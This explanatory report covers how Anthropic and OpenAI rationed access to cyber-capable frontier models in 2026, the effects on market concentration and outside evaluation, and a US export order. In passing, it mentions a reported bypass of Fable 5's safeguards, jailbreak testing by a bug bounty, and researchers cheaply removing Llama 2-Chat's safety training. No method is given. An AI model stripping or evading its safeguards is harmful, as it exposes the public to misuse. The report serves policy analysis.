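# Restricted access to frontier AI models: who decides, and the effects on market concentration and safety oversight

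## What rationing access to an AI model means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available at the time. A few companies, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build such models and charge others to use them. In the years before 2026, customers who could pay the listed price could usually use the newest model as soon as it went on sale. In April 2026, however, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, only to a short list of partners under a programme named Project Glasswing. In June, a US government order led the company to switch off two newer models for all its customers. OpenAI had already held a model back in 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, smaller versions first, because it thought the larger ones would write more convincing fake news (Shevlane,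 2022, *Structured Access*).

Restrictions like these affect how much power a few companies and officials hold over a widely useful technology, and whether anyone else can check that it is safe.

### How people reach a model

A trained model is a very large file of learned numbers, called weights, that does nothing until a computer runs it. The file is information that people can copy and alter, and on the right hardware it is also a tool. A developer can hand over the file, or let people use the model without giving them the file, which Shevlane compares to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

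Developers of frontier models usually keep the weights on servers they own or rent. Customers' software sends requests to those servers over the internet through an application programming interface, or API. A chatbot's website works the same way, except that the user types requests into a page. Because the developer controls the service, it can vet applicants, cap the number of queries, watch for abuse, change the rules later and close accounts. It can also repair the safeguards or retire the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer loses all of these powers over any downloaded copy.

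Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the developer no longer decides who uses it, though others can still restrict access. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own premises required at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at the time, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers, and running DeepSeek v3 required chips worth $256,000. Anyone without that hardware has to rent it from a cloud company, which can refuse to open an account. Governments can also stop the chips at the border, and employers can forbid the software on their machines.

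Many people use a frontier model through a product such as an office suite or a coding assistant, without dealing with the model's developer. Several parties can then refuse them access. The developer can turn away the firm that builds the product. In the early days of GPT-3, for example, OpenAI required outside developers to get approval for their applications, and it preferred a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions to an open-ended one. The firm then chooses which models to include, and the user's employer may also control access to them. Besanson (2026) notes in *The Inference Bottleneck* that Microsoft announced Anthropic's Claude for Copilot Studio, one of its business products, in September 2025. In January 2026 Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, a supplier that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf, with "admin opt-in defaults", which the customer's administrator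 controls rather than the individual worker.

### Four forms of rationing, and how they differ from a high price

Rationing access to an AI model means using a criterion other than price to refuse or delay customers who would pay the asking price. The criterion may be nationality, occupation, a security check or a place on a list.

The mildest form of rationing is a temporary head start. If a model can find flaws in software, the people who maintain that software would like to use it before attackers do. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI and cyber defence, proposes a scheme based on this idea. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities to all defenders, manage access to riskier ones through identity checks and monitoring, and restrict the most dangerous to a few vetted organisations. The report acknowledges that attackers may steal a strong model, build one, or use an open-weight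 model slightly behind the frontier, and that defenders without access would then face them without comparable tools.

Besanson uses two quantities to model a lasting access tier, meaning one with no end date. The tier gap, τ, is (F − B)/F, where F is the capability of the withheld model on a chosen set of tests and B is that of the best model on general sale. The exclusivity, κ, is the fraction of paying customers shut out. A seller that also makes its own applications gains from withholding the better model, because rival applications have to run on the worse one. In Besanson's model, this gain rises with either quantity as long as the other is above zero. For Mythos Preview, he puts τ between 0.25 and 0.40 and κ at about 0.95. The κ figure looks like a rough judgement, although he labels it as observed. The same paper reports that Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers and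 Glasswing has about twelve partners, which would put κ above 0.999 by head count.

Besanson argues that ordinary competition does not remove this advantage, because it lasts as long as the seller withholds the model. That seems too strong, since a rival could build an equally good model and sell it to everyone. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI reportedly had a model of similar ability within weeks, but restricted it too. This fits Besanson's worry that the advantage will last better than it fits his reasoning, because the outcome also depended on the rival's choice. On his account, limiting a capability to a few partners can still leave society better off if wider access would injure third parties.

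From outside, a temporary head start can be hard to distinguish from a lasting tier of access. In *Cut Off*, a May 2026 essay, Leicht sketches a sequence in which a new model goes first to the US security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to firms that have passed strict identity checks, and after some months to everyone. By then the next model has entered the same pipeline. Each head start would be temporary, but the same organisations would always be one generation ahead.

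Withdrawal takes a released model away from people who already have it. It is practical only if the developer has kept the weights to itself. It disrupts customers in a way that a delayed launch does not, because they have already written software around the model, trained their staff on it and perhaps dropped the alternatives. Besanson treats such switching costs as a source of power in their own right, because a seller can be generous until customers depend on it and then offer them less.

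The last form of rationing is indirect. A shortage of something customers need, usually chips, excludes some of them without anyone singling them out. Leicht stresses how much AI differs from ordinary software in this respect. One more copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing, while one more heavy user of a frontier model occupies hardware that could have served somebody else. A developer that runs short of hardware sets quotas or cuts back what it offers, so even customers who can pay have to wait. Leicht thinks cheaper computing does not solve this for customers who need the best model, because the savings apply to last year's capabilities.

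Rationing differs from charging a high price. A price of $10,000 a month excludes nearly everyone, but anyone who can pay it gets access, and a competitor can undercut the seller. Under rationing, offering more money does not secure access. The distinction is not always clear. A developer short of chips can raise its price until the queue disappears, which replaces rationing with a high price. Besanson's own figures mix the two, since his κ for OpenAI counts features that come only with the more expensive Pro subscription. A seller can also give a rival access but serve it badly, with slower answers or shorter input limits. Besanson rightly treats this as a separate practice from tiering, because the rival still gets the same model.

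### Three kinds of concentration

People who say that restricted access "concentrates" AI may mean that there are few sellers, that few people have permission to use the best models, or that few people decide who gets permission.

Economists have a standard measure only for sellers. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares, in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

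A market with a single seller scores 100², or 10,000, while one with many small sellers scores close to zero. In a hypothetical market with four sellers, suppose seller B is shut out and its customers move to the other three in proportion to each seller's size.

| Hypothetical seller | Share before | Share after B is gone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 57.1% |
| B | 30% | none |
| C | 20% | 28.6% |
| D | 10% | 14.3% |
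| **HHI** | **3,000** | **about 4,286** |

The score depends on the assumption that B's customers spread proportionally. If they all went to A, the score would be 5,400. If they split so that C and D each reached 30%, it would be 3,400.

The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the current federal merger guidelines, calls a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, and treats a rise of more than 100 points as significant. A market with five equal sellers scores 2,000, which is above the threshold, and one with six scores 1,667. Federal Trade Commission staff were applying these guidelines to AI deals in January 2026, according to *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026). The thresholds are for mergers, so they have no legal force over a government order or a developer's partner list and serve here only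 as a benchmark.

Market shares suggest that the market was concentrated before any developer rationed access. Besanson reports that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic had 32% of business use of language models through APIs, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. Those three shares alone contribute 2,049 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Measured concentration also depends heavily on how the market is defined. Anthropic was one of several sellers of language models, but for a short time it was close to the only seller of models that could do what Mythos Preview did on security tests.

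The HHI measures concentration among sellers, so it doesn't show whether customers lose access. In the hypothetical above, the score after B's exit is 4,286 whether B's customers spread out as described or all go without. A company could restrict its best model to a dozen users while selling its older ones as before, and the HHI for the whole market would barely change. Something like Besanson's κ is a better guide for permitted users. There is no accepted index for the people who decide on access, so the only measure available is a count of those who can refuse it.

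Concentration among sellers, exclusion of users, and concentration of decisions about access can move in opposite directions. A monopolist that sells to everyone has no competitors but excludes no users. Shevlane raises the idea of a central hub that would host many developers' models and set the terms of access to each, which would help small sellers survive but put the decisions in one place. In a smaller example from early June 2026, Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos on the same day that a White House order set up a voluntary early look at new models for the US government, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. More users gained access while US officials gained a part in the decisions.

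Shevlane draws a legal distinction between the freedom to use a model and the power to set the rules for others. The developer holds that power, so wide use does not by itself give users a say in the rules. Publishing the weights gives more people the freedom but leaves no one, including the public, with the power. Whether that is a gain depends on who would otherwise hold that power. Toh and Jain list three candidates: developers following their own published policies, regulators applying thresholds set in law, and an independent body that certifies each model. They prefer the independent body because self-assessment lacks an outside check and legislation is slow and coarse.

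### Why safety oversight depends on access

Oversight of a frontier model consists of testing before release, outside evaluation, incident reporting, and the power to stop a release. Each fails differently when the people responsible for it lack access to the model.

Testing can affect the decision to release a model only if it happens first. If outsiders can examine only the product on sale, the public already has the model by the time they find a danger. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that the product's safeguards also hide what the underlying model can do, and that query limits may leave too few results for statistical confidence.

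Outside evaluators need, at minimum, permission to send the model questions, which Charnock and colleagues call "black-box" access. "Grey-box" access also shows some of the model's internal workings. "White-box" access shows all of them and lets the evaluator retrain the model to see what it can be made to do. Evaluators also need information about how the company built and tested the model, and they need time. In 2025, the evaluators Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Deeper access carries risks, because an evaluator could leak trade secrets or misuse a version without safeguards, but Charnock and colleagues think contracts and technical controls can probably contain them.

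Evaluators who need non-public access to a model depend on the company they are examining. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant this access through individual contracts whose terms rarely become public, and that developers can influence the timing, the scope and the publication of the results. They also want auditors to examine the company's security practices and decision-making as well as the model, which requires documents and interviews with staff.

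Incident reporting depends on access more than it appears to. EU law requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal. But incidents come to light only if someone is using the model, and investigators need access to the same version to reproduce a failure. If a dozen hand-picked customers report no incidents, that is weak evidence about how the model would behave with millions of users.

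Regulators need evidence to stop a model's release, and the EU's AI Act provides powers both to gather evidence and to act on it. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and may request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, its reasons and the fines for refusal. This power applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The European Commission's *Article 93* then allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

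A recall works only while the developer still controls the model, so once the weights are openly released, no regulator can call back the copies. Anyone with the hardware can then test the model as deeply as they like without a contract. They can also remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

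## How Anthropic and OpenAI choose who gets restricted models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Over the previous few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic argued that the skills that make a model good at repairing such flaws also make it dangerous in the wrong hands. It said it did not yet have safeguards good enough to block the dangerous uses, so it chose who could use the model.

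### Project Glasswing and its invited partners

Anthropic named eleven outside partners in the announcement. Three, Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, run large cloud services. Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom make devices or chips, while Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell network and security products. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, but Anthropic did not name them. Besanson's figure of twelve partners was therefore too low, though even fifty is a tiny fraction of Anthropic's business customers. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this limited release a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models. That was true for finished commercial products,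 though OpenAI had staged the release of GPT-2 seven years earlier.

Partners could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, usually shorter than a word). They were to share information and good practice with each other only "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and the repairs it could disclose.

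In April Anthropic described the kind of organisation it wanted but published no test for admission. It came closer to publishing one on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic said a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The expansion added the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors, and each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model.

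This is a sensible way to choose if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with a short list of partners. When the maintainers of a widely used program fix it, everyone who installs the fix benefits, including people who will never have access to Mythos. But outsiders could not check how Anthropic applied the test. Anthropic made the estimates itself and, as ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* noted, did not name the new partners or their countries. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* listed Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom, the identity-management firm Okta, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency as reported members, but that list is thin evidence of how Anthropic applied the test.

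Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations that wanted access spent the two months after the launch lobbying Anthropic for it.

### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February. On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, it said it would extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Parts of OpenAI's announcement seem clearly to be about Anthropic, though it did not name the company. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and favoured clear criteria, identity checks and, over time, automated decisions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models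 can do towards verifying who uses them.

At the basic level, an individual submits a photograph of a government-issued identity document, which an outside company, Persona, processes. OpenAI's models then refuse fewer of that person's security requests. A higher level gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to be more permissive about security work and to help analyse programs without their source code. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, who had to request it separately. Willison (2026) noted that the best tools still required an extra application through a Google form, and doubted that this differed much from Anthropic's approach. He was right about the higher level, but at the basic level a freelancer unknown to OpenAI could get access by proving their identity.

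Some mocked OpenAI at the end of April for restricting its own model. AppSec Santa (2026) quotes a TechCrunch headline saying that OpenAI had criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos and then done the same. The charge of hypocrisy is a little unfair, because OpenAI had announced on 14 April that GPT-5.4-Cyber would start with vetted users.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels the programme had by 7 May. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, which OpenAI thought was enough for most of their work. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, in a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure for tasks such as simulated attacks authorised by the system's owner. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models also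 had to use a phishing-resistant login.

OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to refuse fewer security tasks than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. Its ordinary users therefore already had nearly all of the new model's abilities, though they ran into refusals on some security tasks. Anthropic gave ordinary users no access to Mythos Preview in April and May, even for work unrelated to security. For most customers, this difference mattered more than whether the companies granted restricted access by invitation or by application.

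OpenAI grouped its security work with companies under the name Daybreak, which it announced on 11 May. According to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*, the launch partners included Cloudflare, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Oracle, and any company could ask OpenAI to scan its software. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were also Glasswing partners. ITPro reported that in June OpenAI added a scheme that let security firms build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into their own products. OpenAI also started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source projects fix reported flaws. More than 30 projects joined, including Python and cURL.

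A firm that wants to become a Daybreak partner fills in a form, and OpenAI's staff contact it if they think its work is "a good fit", according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*. OpenAI had objected to this kind of central decision in April, though here the firm is asking for a commercial partnership, and its employees may still be able to verify themselves for ordinary trusted access. OpenAI also has a restricted model for the life sciences, GPT-Rosalind.

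### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic adopted a design much like OpenAI's. It released one model as both Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos 5, which went to Glasswing partners. Anthropic said at the launch that Fable came with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic switched off the cybersecurity classifiers for Glasswing partners. For either version, Anthropic charged $10 for a million input tokens and $50 for a million output tokens, under half of what Mythos Preview had cost.

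Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from calling such a model too disruptive for any existing safeguard to selling a public version, a change that took nine weeks. As late as 2 June, when it expanded Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards a general release would need, but seven days later it judged its own safeguards robust enough.

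The two statements are only just compatible. On 2 June Anthropic had described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise, and the ones it shipped were strong but deliberately imprecise. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that defeats all the safeguards, in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one. But Fable passed most biology and chemistry questions to the older model, including harmless ones, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported an immediate backlash from AI researchers. If imprecise safeguards were acceptable in June, Anthropic could perhaps have released a version with even less precise ones sooner. It says that it spent the months in between improving the safeguards, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much of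 that time it needed.

After the June export order interrupted access to both models, the company loosened the restrictions in stages. On 21 August it began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, its product for scanning a company's code. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a list of flaws and suggested repairs. In September the company released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public version could now look for vulnerabilities but not write code to exploit them, and its cybersecurity safeguards interrupted users about 60% less often. The company also enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists, developed with the US government.

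On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single list with an application system. Its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered one level of access to less capable models, now had three tiers. All three included Mythos, and Glasswing members moved into the highest. The table gives the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
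|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised simulated attacks | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, running late | None |
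| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |

Individuals prove their identity with a physical document and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and attest to security measures, which become stricter with each tier and include background checks in the upper two. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with recognised certificates and a recent report or client reference. By default, Anthropic also keeps the program's traffic to look for misuse.

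The current versions date from 9 November. Anthropic again offers one underlying model in two forms at the same prices, now $8 and $40 per million tokens (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 is generally available, and Mythos 5.2 is open to applicants in cybersecurity and biomedical research. For a security team in the Cyber Verification Program, the biology safeguards stay in place, and the team's tier determines which cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic relaxes. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) therefore oversimplifies in describing Mythos as the version without the cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

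Besanson's tier gap, τ, gives a rough idea of how much the restriction has narrowed since his estimate of 0.25 to 0.40 for Mythos Preview. On a test of scientific research tasks in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted model scores 75.3% and the public one 74.6%, so the gap is:

τ = (75.3 − 74.6) / 75.3 ≈ 0.01

The gap between Fable and Mythos is far larger on security work. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive tasks in June with the classifiers set to block, Fable made no progress, which puts the gap at 1 for those tasks. The gap is smaller in normal use because an older model handles flagged questions. With Fable 5.2, most applications route flagged security questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A bank that wants the model for spreadsheets loses almost nothing by being outside the program, while a firm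 that tests banks' defences loses a great deal.

### Invitation compared with application

An invitation list is quick to set up and lets the developer start with the software whose failure would do the most harm. But an organisation that the developer overlooks can get access only by persuading it privately. An application process lets people the developer doesn't know apply under published conditions, and it can admit far more users than staff could select by hand. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need advanced security tools. Its invitation list had about 200 members at the time.

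Identity checks confirm who people are but reveal little about what they intend, so both companies also monitor use after admission and ask for more evidence before granting more permissive access. At the upper levels, the evidence resembles that required for a professional licence, including certificates, references and named team leaders. These requirements probably keep out some impostors, but they also favour firms that already have a reputation.

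In both systems, the developer judges the application. Under the October version of its terms, *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may reject an organisation if its main business lies outside defence, if Anthropic cannot confirm its identity, or if it operates in a country where the authorities could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but two careful reviewers could weigh them differently. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days, but the published terms provide no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic also reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

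### Did defenders get a head start?

Both companies justify restricted access mainly by the benefit to defenders. In Anthropic's case, the argument needs four claims to hold:

1. A model like Mythos finds serious flaws much faster than people do.
2. Attackers will before long have a comparable model.
3. Defenders who get the model first can repair many of the flaws before then.
4. The people who run the software install the repairs.

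The evidence for fast discovery is strong. By the start of June, the first fifty or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. The evidence that attackers will catch up is a forecast. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, but its forecast is plausible because OpenAI reportedly had a comparable model within weeks.

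The difficulty of repairing flaws weakens the argument, as Anthropic acknowledged at the time. In its June announcement, it called checking, disclosing and patching flaws the new bottleneck. CyberScoop cited a joint report by three security bodies, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, which concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI to move faster than defenders could patch.

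The June announcement gave the number of flaws that partners had found but not the number that had been repaired. Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until the maintainer repairs it, and an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaw before then.

CyberScoop reported that users of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with access only to Opus 4.8, a model on general sale. Repairs probably go faster when the code's owner runs the tool and has staff to act on the results, and slower when volunteers have to handle reports sent to them. If so, the most important shortage is of people to make the repairs, and widening or narrowing access to Mythos would do little to fix it.

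These numbers show how much defenders found and patched, but they don't isolate the effect of gating, because nobody can observe how much damage attackers would have done if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April 2026. A better test would compare software that Glasswing partners maintain with similar software from firms outside the list, measuring how long serious flaws stayed open and how often attackers exploited them before they were fixed. Anthropic and its partners hold much of the data for this comparison. The argument for giving defenders a head start is good, but until someone makes the comparison, the evidence of how much it achieved is weak.

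### Other reasons to hold a model back

Restricting a model can also benefit a developer that is short of computing capacity, worried about copying, or eager for attention. A developer with any of these motives may also be sincerely concerned about misuse. The companies' conduct since April provides some evidence for judging each motive.

Scarce capacity was certainly a problem for Anthropic. When it launched Fable 5, it expected demand to be very high and hard to predict, so it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers would need to buy usage credits until capacity allowed a return. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as its successor, which may mean that it was expensive to run, and with only fifty users Anthropic did not have to serve mass demand. A lack of hardware may well have made the April decision easier. It cannot explain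 the restrictions since June, because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model at the same price, and a request to one should take about as much hardware as the same request to the other.

A short list of known customers also makes it much harder for a competitor to train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says it wants to prevent this for safety reasons, since someone could release the copied abilities without safeguards, but it also has an obvious commercial interest in not helping to train its rivals' models. It added a classifier against distillation with Fable 5, and with Fable 5.1 it closed a loophole that copiers had used to extract the model's reasoning. Both measures apply to the public version. Once Anthropic was willing to sell Fable to everyone, fear of copying no longer explained much of what it withheld, except perhaps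 the security and biology skills.

The remaining possible motives are publicity and commercial advantage. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is good publicity for it. Axios observed that selective access gives both companies "the best of both worlds", because they can keep risky abilities from attackers and still make money from them as they consider going public. However, the model could do at least part of what Anthropic said, since the maintainers of OpenBSD and other projects patched the flaws that the company described in April.

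Deciding who may build on the model also brings a commercial advantage, and Anthropic's own dates suggest that it had one for a time. Claude Security had Mythos 5 from 21 August, when Anthropic was still working with selected partners to put the model into their products. Under the October terms, other security firms could apply to use Mythos in services run by their own staff, but not to sell a product built on it. By early December they could apply with a defensive product whose customers never direct the model, which is roughly what Claude Security is. They still could not offer products that let customers prompt the model. These facts fit Besanson's worry about sellers that make their own applications fairly well, although the delay had a safety rationale and lasted only months.

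Anthropic says it wants as many people as possible to have these abilities once it can offer them safely, and it has widened access several times since April. When it launched Glasswing, it also suggested that such work might eventually belong with an independent body. Eight months later, Anthropic was still making the decisions itself, with the US government involved at the top tier. OpenAI responds to the charge of favouritism by saying it prefers objective criteria, which is convincing for the basic identity check but less convincing for Daybreak partnerships.

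### Who was left out

Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that large companies rely on, but few of them were on the first list. In April they could ask for access through a separate Anthropic programme for open-source projects, and the Linux Foundation was a partner. Anthropic expanded its support in August by announcing $35 million in credits, but it planned to begin with a small number of larger grants to organisations that help maintainers. Since October individual maintainers have been able to apply directly for Defense Access, which requires a paid plan. Mythos costs extra on the cheapest plan.

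OpenAI began giving individuals access earlier. By April it had also given free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects. Maintainers with full-time jobs elsewhere may find a scan less welcome than it sounds, since each result is another report to check. Patch the Planet at least takes that problem as its starting point.

Some companies are excluded for reasons that have little to do with trust. In early December, companies that bought Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, could not join the Cyber Verification Program unless they already had an exemption from Anthropic's data-retention rules, because Bedrock did not yet support the human review of safety alerts that the program requires. A hospital group using Bedrock might have met every other condition and still had to wait.

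Access has been less predictable for foreign institutions. All eleven partners that Anthropic named in April were American. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries, but Mythos 5.1 went at first only to organisations in the United States. Anthropic was working with the US government to extend it to others at home and abroad. A foreign power company that joined the programme in June could therefore have been without access to the newest model in September.

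## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched both models off for everyone, including foreign partners and American customers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) called this the first US use of export controls to take a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market. Fable returned within three weeks, as did Mythos for some users. The order's legality remains unresolved.

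### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. By the end of that week, US officials had learned of a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. This type of letter notifies a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

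"Foreign national" here broadly means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a Spanish engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office as well as a customer in Madrid. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut everyone off because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed on sale.

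R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains why it is hard to limit a model to Americans. People open an account with an email address and a form that doesn't ask for nationality, they can disguise their location with cheap software, and an American could pass the model's answers to anyone. R Street overstates the problem when it calls compliance "completely impossible". OpenAI was already checking some users' identity documents for its security programme. Anthropic could not have set up such checks in ninety minutes, but with a few weeks' notice it could probably have restored service to customers who proved they were American.

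After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions. Without the exemption, a US organisation such as a bank could have used Mythos only if it kept the model away from every foreign citizen on its staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and he left the restrictions on Fable in place.

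On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable became available again on Anthropic's own services the next day, and on the large cloud platforms soon after.

| Dates in 2026 | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Anyone | Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | None | None |
| 26 to 30 June | None | US organisations on the government's list |
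| From 1 July | Anyone | Approved US organisations, with others to follow |

The last row shows how much influence the government kept. From 30 June, Anthropic needed no licence to give Mythos 5 to a partner abroad, but it said that day that it was still coordinating with the government over which further partners, domestic and foreign, would regain access.

### The two provisions behind the letter

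The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also serve a military purpose. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations. It usually publishes a list of controlled items and the countries to which exporting each one requires a licence. Neither model was on such a list, so Lutnick needed another legal basis. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions he cited.

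Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. This was the basis for treating the models as controlled technology before the department had written any rule about them.

The legal basis for the order was section 744.22(b) of the regulations. It lets the Bureau require a particular company to get a licence for specified exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia. The requirement takes effect as soon as the Bureau notifies the company, without a public consultation. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* confirms that Lutnick gave this risk as his reason. According to Gizmodo, he did not mention cybersecurity.

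Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the department had regularly sent is-informed letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment to stop sales to particular buyers in China, often before it published a broader rule. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner, so even a programmer in Toronto lost access because Chinese or Russian military intelligence might want the model.

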